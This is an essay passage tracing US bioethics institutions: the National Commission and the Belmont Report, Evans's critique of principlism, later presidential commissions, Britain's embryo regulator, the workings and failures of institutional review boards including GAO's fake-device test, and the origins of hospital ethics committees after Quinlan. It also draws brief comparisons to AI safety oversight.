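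The commissioners were more independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which housed them and funded much of the research they were judging. NIH had given them one of its career officials, Charles Lowe, as executive director, and he had brought two of his staff with him. Within months the members decided he could not serve both NIH and the commission and asked him to resign. After that, the staff used transcripts of the members' discussions to draft what the members had agreed. Gray thinks the members also worked well together because they met every month and had dinner together on the first evening.

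### *The Belmont Report*

*The Belmont Report* dates from 1978, though some writers give 1976 or 1979. The commissioners discussed ethical principles for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, which gave the report its name. They sent the finished text to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare on September 30, 1978, and the department published it for comment in the *Federal Register* on April 18, 1979.

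The commissioners first separated research from medical practice. A doctor practising medicine aims only to help a particular patient, whereas a researcher tests a hypothesis to learn something that applies more widely. A doctor who tries something new is not necessarily doing research, but a board should review any activity that has an element of research. The commissioners then set out three principles, each with a practical duty.

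Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions if they can, and protecting those who cannot. It requires researchers to obtain informed consent, which means giving people enough information, making sure they understand it, and putting no improper pressure on them. Doctors had often followed their profession's custom in deciding what to tell patients. The commissioners thought this was inadequate for research, because there is no custom to follow when nobody knows what will happen. They suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, meaning someone who understands that their own care does not depend on the experiment. They acknowledged that the principle can support opposite conclusions. Prisoners, for example, have as much right as anyone else to volunteer, but may feel unable to refuse.

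Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to produce as much benefit with as little harm as possible. Researchers and review boards must compare the likely risks with the likely benefits, look for safer ways to get the same knowledge, and ask whether the study needs human subjects. Benefits to other people can sometimes justify a risk to the subject if the researchers have protected the subject's rights, but nothing can justify brutal or inhumane treatment.

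Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commissioners recalled that poor patients on hospital wards had once served as research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care. They also cited Tuskegee, where researchers used rural Black men to study a disease that also affected other groups. Researchers must choose subjects for reasons related to the problem they are studying, not because those people are easy to find or manipulate. They should recruit adults before children, and less burdened groups before people in institutions.

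Much of this structure came from Congress, which had instructed the commission to consider the boundary between research and accepted medicine, the weighing of risks and benefits, the selection of subjects, and informed consent. *The Belmont Report* covers little beyond those four topics. Congress had also asked for "basic ethical principles", so the commissioners' main contribution was to choose three and connect each one with a duty that a review board could check.

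The Belmont Report made modest claims for its principles. It described them as among those "generally accepted in our cultural tradition", warned that they would not always settle a dispute, and declined to make any policy on social experiments. Unlike most of the commission's reports, it recommended no particular regulation. Instead, the commission asked the Secretary to adopt the whole text as a statement of policy.

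### Why officials liked principles

Tom Beauchamp, the report's main author, was writing his textbook with James Childress at the same time. They treated avoiding harm as a principle separate from beneficence, which made four principles instead of three. Principlism soon spread from research to hospital care, a subject on which the commission had produced only one minor report. Beauchamp and Childress later presented the principles as part of a "common morality" that people everywhere share, a much larger claim than the commissioners had made.

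John Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, has spent much of his career explaining why this method won. In *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (2000), he traces its appeal to a Western view that people far from a public decision should be able to understand and check how it was made. A short list of principles suits officials who must approve thousands of experiments they will never see, and it lets review boards in different cities explain their decisions in the same terms. The claim to a common morality also helps, because officials do not want a rule they impose on everyone to look like the opinion of a few professors.

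Principlism was also easy to teach, and First Things' *A Matter of Principles?*, a review of a book by principlism's critics, suggests that doctors and nurses may have wanted clear terms for their problems. Many of them might have adopted it without encouragement from the state. But the National Research Act supports Evans, since Congress asked for principles in 1974, before Beauchamp and Childress had published theirs.

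The Belmont principles gave officials a common vocabulary more than repeatable answers. Two boards can agree on all the principles and still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. One person Gray surveyed worried that researchers and boards now recited the principles uncritically, as a "mantra".

### Ends and means in genetic engineering

Evans also thinks the state's interest changed what bioethicists argued about. His main example is human genetic engineering. When scientists began to discuss it in the late 1950s, they were speaking to the general public, which looked to theologians for answers to moral questions. Scientists and theologians argued about ends. They disagreed over whether science should aim at health, economic efficiency or a more perfect species, and over what a human being is.

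In *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, Evans contrasts this with argument about means, in which people accept a goal and ask only whether a particular technology is a good way to reach it. The theologian James Gustafson saw the change coming in the 1970s, when he complained that religious ethicists were adopting problems that scientists had already defined. He thought asking whether to switch off Patient Y's respirator was not so different from asking whether a carpenter's helper should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

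Evans argues in *Playing God?* (2002) that geneticists encouraged this change deliberately. Theologians were challenging them in public, and Congress might have responded by deciding which goals genetic research could pursue. The geneticists asked for government advisory committees, which would make this less likely. Stevens quotes Evans's conclusion that in this new setting "one choice was impossible", that of not doing any human genetic engineering.

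His example is *Splicing Life* (1982), a report on genetic engineering by the President's Commission, a successor to the National Commission. Religious critics had accused scientists of "playing God". To a theologian this was an objection to genetic engineering itself, but the commission interpreted it as a worry about safety, which a committee can regulate. NIH then set up a subcommittee on gene therapy, which issued guidance in 1985 on how scientists should submit proposals. Some former members and staff of the President's Commission later thought the tone of *Splicing Life* had been too soothing.

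According to Ritola's review of the book, Evans criticises two rival explanations for the narrowing of the debate, one based on the growth of democracy and the other on long-term historical change. A reviewer in The Christian Century concluded from the book that bioethicists "give cover" to scientists and that advisory commissions had excluded the public, its elected representatives and the churches.

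### Could a commission say no?

The National Commission's first report, which covered research on living human fetuses, supports Evans's argument well. Congress had banned the department from funding this research, except to save the fetus, until the commission made its recommendations, and had given the commission only four months. The members disagreed profoundly about abortion but agreed on conditions for the research, and these advisers' rules replaced the temporary ban that elected politicians had imposed.

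Research on prisoners had the opposite outcome. Former members and staff told Gray that their 1976 report had helped to end it, and some of them regretted this. They also thought that the commission had discouraged psychosurgery, which is brain surgery to change behaviour or emotions. The report's effect on prison research is hard to measure, because drug companies and other federal agencies paid for most of that research and the department's rules did not cover them.

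The guidance on gene therapy was also limited, covering only changes to a patient's own body cells, which the patient's children do not inherit. The advisers had approved a way forward for these changes but not for ones that children would inherit.

Evans's claim is therefore too strong if it means that advisory bodies never refused anything. It holds up better as a claim about their reasons for refusing. The commissioners worried that prisoners could not choose freely, which is an objection to how researchers found their subjects, and they did not have to decide whether the knowledge was worth having. Principles about consent, risk and fairness can stop an experiment, but they give a committee no way to say that the experiment's purpose is wrong.

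The National Commission did have one chance to discuss purposes. Congress had kept a remnant of Mondale's plan in the Act, a "special study" of what advances in biomedical research would mean for individuals and society. The commissioners gave most of the work to a contractor, who surveyed experts. The result was a thick volume that opened with the commission's own ten-page report. The department published the volume in May 1979 as *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* and asked for comments. A former staff member described it as one of three reports that "sank like a rock".

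Gray's explanation for the failure is less suspicious than Evans's. The department had chosen members for their knowledge of research on fetuses, children and mentally ill people, and none of them took much interest in the broader question. There was also no agency waiting to turn the answer into regulations. Both explanations may be right, since officials tend to appoint people who can answer the questions that officials need to settle. The precedent is discouraging for AI safety, because the field's central worry about where a technology is heading is much closer to Mondale's question than to the rules for consent.

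### The President's Commission, 1980 to 1983

Congress came closer to Mondale's idea in 1978, when it authorised the President's Commission to study ethical problems in medical care as well as in research. The president appointed its members, and it was independent of NIH and could choose some of its own subjects. It spent less than $4 million in all. Its chairman, the lawyer Morris Abram, had helped Jimmy Carter win the presidency and knew medical ethics mainly as a patient who had received experimental treatment. He left much of the intellectual leadership to the staff director, Alexander Capron, an expert on medical law. Many of the staff already thought of themselves as bioethicists, unlike the National Commission's staff a few years earlier.

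The commission had the most influence when judges and legislators already needed an answer. *Defining Death* (1981) recommended a legal definition that covered patients whose brains had stopped working while a machine kept their hearts beating, and most states adopted it. The commission's 1983 report on decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment, a subject it chose itself, became a standard guide for hospitals. Gray found that 36 court cases had cited it by 1993, three of them in the Supreme Court. He found much less evidence that the commission's report on informed consent had changed what doctors did. One former member or staffer told him, "Doctors don't take informed consent seriously."

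Influential reports were not always well argued. Several staff members thought *Defining Death* was philosophically weak, and one said the director had largely suppressed dissent to reach a conclusion that the medical and legal professions were already approaching. These are the memories of people who lost an internal argument, but philosophers outside the commission published similar criticisms.

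*Securing Access to Health Care* (1983) came closest to a debate about ends, since it dealt with what a society owes to people who cannot afford treatment. The commission concluded that society had an obligation to them, but avoided saying that they had a right to care. By then Ronald Reagan was president, and eight of the eleven members had been replaced during the commission's last year. Some former colleagues thought the new conservative members had weakened the report. Most of those who answered Gray saw little effect on policy, although the argument influenced later discussion. Only five of the eighteen former members he wrote to replied, so his evidence comes mostly from the staff.

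Congress then tried to run a bioethics committee of its own. Choosing the members took almost two and a half years. The committee was supposed to report on human genetic engineering, fetal research and the feeding of dying patients, but it lasted only from September 1988 to September 1989.

### Stem cells and the President's Council

By the 1990s commissions were discussing human embryo research, an issue on which Americans did not share a common morality. Conservatives dismissed the work of an NIH panel on embryo research, and then that of Bill Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission. Clinton's commission expired in 2001, and George W. Bush replaced it with the President's Council on Bioethics, according to *Bioethics and Culture*. Bush had decided to limit federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines from embryos scientists had already destroyed. He chose Leon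 Kass, a conservative bioethicist, to chair the Council.

Kass's Council wrote long philosophical reports on human dignity and on using biotechnology in the pursuit of happiness, the kind of work Evans says commissions had stopped doing. It also recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain their cells. The administration later dismissed two members who had dissented from the cloning report, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Many bioethicists concluded that it was removing people who disagreed with the president.

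Scientists who wanted to do the research found another source of money in California, where voters approved Proposition 71 in 2004. It provided $3 billion for a state institute of regenerative medicine, which did not need the approval of any federal ethics body. In 2005 the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno described the arrangement that was breaking down as a "Great Bioethics Compromise", in which bioethicists monitored science and occasionally slowed it. He feared that the field might not survive in its familiar form, and some of his colleagues began to call for a "progressive bioethics" to oppose the conservatives.

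The Council is the hardest case for the claim that a commission cannot say no, because its majority argued about ends and recommended that scientists stop. Evans argues that officials avoid such arguments because a public dispute about ends reveals that citizens disagree about them, and a commission that takes one side can no longer claim to speak for everyone. The reaction to the Council fits this account, since liberals treated it much as conservatives had treated Clinton's commission.

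In *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2011), Evans proposed that bioethicists give up some of their work to protect the rest. According to a bioethicist's review in Commonweal, social scientists would find out which values the public applies to a new technology, and bioethicists would then work out which policies served those values. Evans expected bioethicists to say no much more often if they took religious concerns seriously. Surveys might give commissions a better claim to speak for the public than common morality does, because, as Evans points out, nobody has checked whether people would choose the four principles. But surveys would not resolve a dispute like the one over embryos, where the public is divided.

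### Britain's regulator

Britain set up a permanent regulator on the advice of one committee. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into in vitro fertilisation and research on embryos. Her committee recommended in 1984 that scientists be allowed to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and that any later research be a crime. Parliament enacted these proposals in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which has licensed clinics and laboratories since 1991.

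Warnock's committee had therefore recommended allowing some embryo research and banning the rest, and Parliament enacted both recommendations. No American commission achieved this with embryos. Politics probably explains the difference as much as the quality of the advice does. A British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, whereas an American commission had to persuade a department, a president or fifty state legislatures.

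Wilson, in *The making of British bioethics*, attributes the field's rise to changing political concerns and to the ambitions of particular people and professions, who helped create the demand for their own expertise. Other historians have often traced it to test-tube babies. Wilson also stresses how long British doctors and scientists held on to what he calls club regulation, in which members of a profession set and police their own ethical rules. The new regulator governed fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, but doctors kept much more of their old authority over ordinary medicine than their American colleagues did. British bioethicists thus helped to establish a stronger institution than the Americans had, but it covered a smaller area.

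### After the last commission

Barack Obama replaced the Council with a commission under Amy Gutmann, the president of the University of Pennsylvania, and asked it for "practical policy options". Popp, a journalist at the university's alumni magazine, describes how far the commission moved from the Council. It recommended 14 changes to the practices that protect human subjects. Its 192-page report on synthetic biology proposed that scientists build "suicide genes" into artificial organisms to limit their lifespan, and never used the phrase "human dignity". The commission had returned to debating means rather than ends, and this caused much less conflict.

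Obama's commission closed in 2017. Neither Donald Trump, in his first term, nor Joe Biden appointed another, so the United States went through the Covid-19 pandemic without a national bioethics commission. Smaller bodies still advised particular agencies. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the Department of Health and Human Services disbanded one of the most important, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, whose outside experts had advised the department on the rules for research on people.

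Moreno thinks the danger goes beyond any one committee. In his interview with The MIT Press Reader, he describes international bioethics as a patchwork of commissions, professional bodies and shared norms that nobody can enforce. He fears it will weaken as governments abandon other international rules. Researchers did not always have to obtain consent, and Moreno worries that people quickly forget what led to the requirement, which he calls "a decision that humanity has made."

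Moreno also has doubts about how well the ideas of the 1970s, which were meant to protect individuals from researchers, suit a pandemic. AIDS activists later appealed to personal autonomy to gain a voice in drug trials, but opponents of vaccination now use the same principle against public health measures. Moreno wants the ethics of public health to come first. Nobody in the federal government now has the job of debating that question, as the National Commission once debated and worked out the rules for research, which are still in force.

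## Research review boards since 1974

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve most American research on human subjects before it begins. About 2,300 boards were active in 2021, more than half at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Congress wrote the boards into law with the National Research Act of 1974, but the government had required them since 1966, before bioethics had any research centres.

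### Lawyers and liability

The boards descend from a committee at the Clinical Center, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sociologist Laura Stark traces how boards deliberate today to this committee's work in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *Laura Stark, "Behind Closed Doors"*, New Books Network's summary of her book. At the time, NIH scientists discussed a study with the investigator in the room because they assumed nobody knew the methods or the patients better.

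NIH relied on peer review of grant applications to vet researchers at other institutions. Surgeon General Luther Terry thought this screened out anyone likely to behave badly, but government lawyers disagreed, according to Stark's *Victims in Our Own Minds* (2007), which draws on federal archives. "Too much has and can happen," one lawyer wrote in 1965. Grants had grown very fast since 1958, and a recent scandal had shown the legal danger. In 1963, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had injected live cancer cells into patients without telling them what the injections contained. One of the doctors had federal money, and the patients' lawyers argued that NIH should pay.

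The lawyers cared about rights as well as money. One told the Surgeon General that only the individual, "with all his ignorance, superstitions and foibles", could decide whether to take part in research, and that he could refuse for no reason at all.

In February 1966 Terry's successor, William Stewart, did what the lawyers wanted and told universities and hospitals with Public Health Service grants to have a committee review research on people before it started. He wrote that "the wisdom and sound professional judgment of you and your staff" would determine what counted as consent, risk and the rights of subjects. Stark concludes that the main aim was to move responsibility from NIH to the researchers' employers. The government thus chose many local committees over the kind of national authority that Jay Katz later called for.

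Stewart acted a few months before Beecher published his article on unethical experiments and three years before the Hastings Center opened, so bioethicists inherited the boards. The main contribution of bioethicists came in the 1970s, when the National Commission gave the boards principles to apply.

Federal funding and drug regulation then spread the boards across the country. An institution that wants federal research grants must sign an assurance that it will follow the rules. In 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the requirement to drug and device research outside institutions, such as trials in private doctors' offices. In 1991 the government combined the rules for federally funded research into one policy, the Common Rule, which about twenty departments and agencies now follow.

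### How a review works

The current Common Rule, set out in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a review board to have at least five members from different backgrounds. One must be mainly a scientist, one mainly a non-scientist, and one must have no connection with the institution, but none has to be an ethicist. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review.

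The institution that runs a review board chooses its members and provides its staff. On university and hospital boards, most members are professors, doctors and other employees who receive no extra pay and fit the work around their jobs. Independent boards, which are not tied to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, often pay their members and meet at least weekly.

A researcher sends the board a detailed study plan, called a protocol, along with the consent form and supporting documents. Some low-risk work, such as most anonymous surveys, is exempt. One experienced member can approve other minimal-risk studies or ask for changes, but cannot refuse them. Everything else goes to a full meeting, where a majority of the members, including a non-scientist, must be present, and a majority of those present must approve.

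Before approving a study, the board must find that the risks are as low as a sound design allows and reasonable compared with the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that the researchers will choose subjects fairly, obtain and document informed consent, protect privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs of harm. Studies of children, prisoners and other vulnerable people need extra safeguards.

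Under the federal rules, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. This protects researchers from board members who dislike the political implications of a study. It also writes into regulation the preference for means over ends that Evans described. If an experiment is safe for its volunteers but will teach people how to make a virus deadlier, the board has no grounds to refuse it. Most of the harms that worry AI safety researchers would likewise fall outside a board's remit, because they would happen to people who were not in the experiment.

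A board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that the board has not approved. The board must review riskier studies at least once a year, and it can suspend or end any study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

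Boards approve a study with modifications about 95 percent of the time and rarely approve or refuse one outright, according to Stark, who observed three of them (Rubenstein 2012, *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*). In practice, boards use the power to refuse mostly to make researchers change their plans, usually the consent form.

Two federal offices oversee the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the health department conducts or pays for, and the FDA covers tests of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays. Some privately funded research, such as a trial of a new surgical technique, falls under neither. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. OHRP averaged about seven, which is less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees. The FDA put 4 percent of its inspections in its most serious category of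 violation, while OHRP found boards breaking the rules in about half of its 29 routine inspections. OHRP's figure includes lesser violations, but its officials also say their inspections are more thorough, because they sit in on a meeting and read more protocols.

### One study, many boards

Studies run at several sites show how differently review boards can treat the same project. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one project on improving the quality of care through 14 American boards. Twelve gave it a quick review by a single member, and two sent it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent from participants. The risks to participants were the same everywhere, so at least some of these boards demanded either too much or too little.

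This was one small, low-risk study, but European researchers reported a similar problem on a larger scale. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes an observational study of patients with brain injuries, many of whom could not consent for themselves. Procedures varied between boards, which the researchers thought was likely due to differences in national law. American boards all work under the same federal rules, so their disagreements need another explanation.

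Stark argues that boards build up "local precedents". Words such as "risk" and "benefit" are vague, so members settle a new case by recalling how they settled an earlier one. Over the years, a board's decisions become consistent with each other but diverge from those of other boards. At one meeting she attended, a psychologist persuaded his colleagues to stretch a rule for a researcher because he knew her to be conscientious. A distant committee could not have done that, but it also could not have favoured her for being a colleague. Stark admits that she studied some of the better boards, partly because those were willing to let her in.

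*Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* (2013) notes that repeated local reviews can also delay a large trial and leave patients at different hospitals with different consent forms for no ethical reason. Since 2020 the government has required a single board for most federally funded research at more than one institution. It is less clear how much delay the boards themselves cause. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the boards took an average of 14 days to approve the project, while researchers at the sites took an average of 45 days to submit it. The rules, which the paper describes as unclear and open to different readings, may have slowed the researchers.

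### Does review protect anyone?

Nobody knows how well boards protect research subjects. GAO found four articles that had systematically reviewed the published research or the tools for assessing boards, and none had found a validated measure of protection. Neither OHRP nor the FDA had tried to assess how well boards protect subjects. The health department's inspector general had asked for such measures in 1998, and Obama's bioethics commission asked again in 2011.

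The effect of review boards is hard to measure, partly because a board is only one safeguard among several. If nobody is hurt in a trial, the reason may be a careful researcher, the sponsor's monitors or luck. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the law requires review of nearly all the research that anyone would want to compare. During the last revision of the Common Rule, officials considered a national database of injuries to research subjects, but commenters doubted that it would allow fair comparisons, and officials left it out of the final rule.

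Conflicts of interest are easier to measure. In a survey of board members at academic institutions, published in 2015, a quarter of those with a conflict admitted voting on a study it affected, and a fifth did not always disclose it, down from 45 percent in 2005. Members reported this themselves, so the true figures may be higher. The Common Rule bars such votes, but no federal rule requires an institution to manage its own financial interest in a study its board is reviewing.

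The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services find a way to measure whether review boards work. Officials held public meetings and consulted an advisory committee, which the department later disbanded. GAO then marked the recommendation as carried out, although the department had adopted no new measure. In December 2025 the department's Office for Human Research Protections said that staff cuts were slowing its work on GAO's other recommendations.

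### The fake device

GAO had already tested review boards with a fictitious study. Its investigators invented a surgical device, which they described only vaguely, and a medical device company with a mailbox for an address. They forged a medical licence and a CV for the researcher, then asked three independent boards to approve a plan to test the device on women after surgery. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, reported the results to Congress.

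One board approved the plan unanimously. Its members thought the device was "probably very safe" and accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared it, which a search of the agency's website would have disproved. They mainly asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. The other two boards asked for documents the investigators could not easily forge, such as the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. A member of one of these boards called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

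The investigators also invented a board. They advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the health department through an online form. A real company then sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The fake board could legally have approved the plan without registering, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. The department also approved the fake company's assurance, which named the fake board as its reviewer. Officials said they received about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month and had three people to process them.

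The test cannot show how often boards make such mistakes. GAO tested only three boards, all independent, and chose them partly because their paperwork was light. The head of Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, told the trade publication BioWorld that boards do not have to check applicants' credentials and that he could hardly imagine why anyone would submit a fraudulent trial. That is a fair defence for accepting the licence, which fooled all three boards, but it does not explain why Coast never asked for the animal results. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

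### Boards as businesses

Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. Covid restrictions on universities and hospitals may explain some of the latest increase, but the independent boards' share had been growing for years. By 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, were handling about 92 percent of that share, or more than two-fifths of all the drug research in the data. Private equity firms, which buy companies to resell at a profit, owned both companies, and each had grown by buying smaller boards.

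Companies now pay for a larger share of clinical trials, and they want quick reviews. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The single-board rule also helped independent boards because they had the most experience reviewing for many sites at once.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that private equity's emphasis on profit and speed might make boards less attentive to harm. Customers can leave a commercial board they find too strict. But some experts also credited private investment with better-trained staff. University boards also have a financial conflict of interest, because research grants partly fund their institutions. The FDA found violations in its most serious category in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent overall.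 The gap is modest, and the most common violations were poor minutes and missing written procedures, so the figures are weak evidence about harm to patients.

The FDA's inspections were also poorly targeted. GAO reports that, in a 2024 FDA assessment, independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect the independent boards that handle the most research at least once every five years.

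### Too close to the institution

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, thinks boards defer to the institutions that house them. His best-known example is from his own university. In 2003 Dan Markingson, a young man with psychosis, joined a study of antipsychotic drugs there, funded by the drug maker AstraZeneca. A court had suspended an order committing him to an institution on condition that he follow his doctors' advice, and his psychiatrist was running the study. His mother tried for months to get him out. He killed himself in 2004. The university denied wrongdoing for years, until Minnesota's legislative auditor reported serious ethical problems in 2015.

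Elliott's *The Occasional Human Sacrifice* (2024) follows people who exposed abusive research, including Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee who began objecting to the Tuskegee study in 1966. A government panel made up almost entirely of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue, and Buxtun eventually took the story to the press. The Common Rule requires boards to have procedures for reporting problems, but it does not protect the people who report them.

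Elliott's cases show how little a board may see after it has approved a study, but not how often boards fail, because he chose cases that became scandals. Kutz describes a man who died in 2002 in a trial of an antipsychotic in Texas, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to someone with no licence to practise medicine, and the FDA later found that the board had not supervised it adequately. Only two of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed in its later inquiry said they made routine visits to research sites. Officials at two of the others said they expected a trial's sponsor to oversee the sites and report violations to the board.

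### In the way of research

The opposite complaint is that boards prevent harmless or valuable work. In 2006 Malcolm Feeley, then president of the Law and Society Association, told its members that graduate students on his campus called the boards "Committees for the Prevention of Research on Human Subjects". Stark, who was there, recalls that the audience loved the line. Feeley argued that boards censor research before it takes place, judge its merits and leave researchers little recourse.

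In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argued that officials designed the rules with medicine and psychology in mind and then imposed them on the rest of the social sciences without good evidence of harm there. Stark objects that the policy covered social scientists from 1966, when Congress was already worried about psychological tests and invasions of privacy. She is right that officials meant to cover social scientists, but the rules could still suit their work badly. The government has since partly accepted the criticism. Its latest revision of the Common Rule took oral history and journalism out of review and widened the exemptions for surveys and interviews.

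Other critics say that review boards lead to deaths by delaying treatments. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main moral goal for bioethics should be to "get out of the way". These critics argue that a board will face blame if a volunteer dies in a study it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for patients who died because a treatment arrived late, so it will be more cautious than the patients themselves would want.

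Covid gave these critics their strongest example. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them, so they do not have to wait for people to catch the disease. Supporters said in early 2020 that this could bring vaccines into use months sooner, and thousands of people offered to take part. Britain approved the first Covid challenge study only in February 2021, after ordinary trials had produced several vaccines. The time lost is hard to estimate, because scientists first had to grow a suitable strain and find a safe dose, and infecting healthy young volunteers would not have shown whether a vaccine protected old people.

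Defenders of academic bioethics reply that the critics are blaming the wrong people. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist, co-wrote the best-known early proposal for Covid challenge trials. Board staff and members make the decisions that delay research, and they are responding to federal rules and their institutions' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Sometimes the federal Office for Human Research Protections is stricter than the board. Johns Hopkins University's board had let through a project in which Michigan hospitals used a short checklist to prevent infections from intravenous lines. In 2007 the federal office decided that the project had needed fuller review, which interrupted the work, but it relented a few months later after public protests.

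Several critics in effective altruism have accepted the correction and now say they object to institutionalised research ethics. But the correction goes a little too far. Bioethicists on the National Commission helped write the principles that boards apply, and hospitals and universities defend cautious decisions by appealing to a consensus in bioethics that often does not exist. Academic bioethicists are in the best position to correct these claims of consensus. If they don't, hospitals and universities will keep using the field's reputation to justify decisions that many bioethicists would oppose.

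### What the law did and what expertise did

The boards are widespread because they have legal power. Universities and hospitals set them up to avoid losing federal grants, and researchers send them proposals because they are not allowed to start without approval. This did not depend on the members knowing any ethics. The fictitious board that GAO created had a registration number and a listing in the government's directory, as real boards do, though none of its members knew anything about medicine.

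The three boards that reviewed the fake device had the same authority to refuse it but differed in expertise. Two refused because their members understood surgery and knew what evidence of safety should look like, which is mostly medical and regulatory knowledge. The third approved a device that nobody had tested, though it did obtain an easily readable consent form. Consent is the part of research ethics that bioethicists have developed most fully.

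Evaluators inside AI companies have the reverse combination of a good deal of technical expertise and no comparable legal power to stop a project. The boards' history suggests that legal power would make outside review universal fairly quickly, but would not make it good. It might also change what people mean by safety. Stark told Rubenstein that Americans have come to define ethical research as research a board has approved, and she did not think the two should necessarily be the same.

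## Hospital ethics consultants and their certification, 1976 to today

Most moral disputes in a hospital are about ordinary treatment, not research. A family may disagree with a doctor about keeping a dying patient on a machine, or relatives may disagree about who should decide for someone who can no longer speak. In ethics consultation, a hospital's ethics committee or consultant advises patients, families and staff on such cases. This work brought bioethicists closer to patients than the commissions had, but consultants can usually only make recommendations, while a review board can stop an experiment.

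### The Quinlan case

In 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, was in a coma in a New Jersey hospital, and a ventilator kept her breathing. Her father, Joseph, asked her doctors to remove it. They refused, and state prosecutors argued that removing it would be a crime.

In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court made Karen Ann Quinlan's father her guardian and let him choose her doctors. If those doctors saw no reasonable possibility that she would regain awareness, they were to consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee" or a similar body. If the committee agreed, the doctors could remove the ventilator and nobody would face civil or criminal liability.

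The judges took the idea from a 1975 law review article by Karen Teel, a paediatrician. She wrote that many hospitals already had ethics committees and that many doctors would welcome sharing the responsibility. The judges most liked this "diffusion of professional responsibility for decision", which they compared to having several judges hear an appeal. They also thought that a committee could catch relatives or doctors with unworthy motives, and that asking a court to confirm every such decision would be "impossibly cumbersome".

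The judges mainly wanted to free doctors from the fear of being sued or prosecuted. They also asked the committee to assess the patient's chance of recovery, which is a medical question rather than an ethical one. George Annas, the law professor who criticised the National Commission, called the decision "legal comfort for doctors".

### From a few committees to most hospitals

In 1983 the President's Commission printed a model law on ethics committees as an appendix to its report on life-sustaining treatment. Prosnitz had drafted it in *Hospital Ethics Committees* for a society of lawyers and doctors, which did not necessarily endorse it. The bill allowed any hospital to set up a committee of nine: two physicians, a psychiatrist, a lawyer, an administrator, a social worker, a member of the clergy, a patients' advocate and someone from the community. It reserved no seat for a nurse or an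 ethicist. The committee would meet within three days of a request and give nonbinding advice. If a dying patient could not decide for himself and his family or doctor rejected the advice, the case would go to court. Members would be completely immune from lawsuits.

The same appendix contained a national survey by the psychiatrist Stuart Youngner and his colleagues, who telephoned 602 hospitals. Of the 400 with more than 200 beds, 17 (4.3 percent) had ethics committees. None of the 202 smaller hospitals had one, so the researchers estimated that about 1 percent of all American hospitals did. Teel's claim that "many hospitals" had them was therefore a large exaggeration. Seven of the 17 committees were in New Jersey, where the Quinlan decision had prompted most of them.

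These committees reviewed an average of about one case a year. Doctors made up 57 percent of the members, and only a quarter of the committees let patients ask for a meeting. The chairs thought the committees worked well. Most named legal protection for the hospital and its staff as a major benefit, but they rated the committees as less effective at giving patients and families more influence.

By 1985, 60 percent of hospitals had a committee, according to a passage from Robert Baker that Muehlhauser quotes. Part of the rise from 4 percent two years earlier may come from differences in counting. Youngner's group had excluded eight of the 25 committees that hospitals first reported, because they did not advise on individual cases before the decision. Still, a rise that large must reflect many new committees.

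State legislatures did little to bring about hospital ethics committees. According to the law professor Pope, only a handful passed laws on them. In 1984 the federal government encouraged hospitals to set up committees to review the care of newborns, but did not require it. Hospitals had their own reasons to set up ethics committees, since the Quinlan judges had shown that a committee's agreement could protect doctors from liability.

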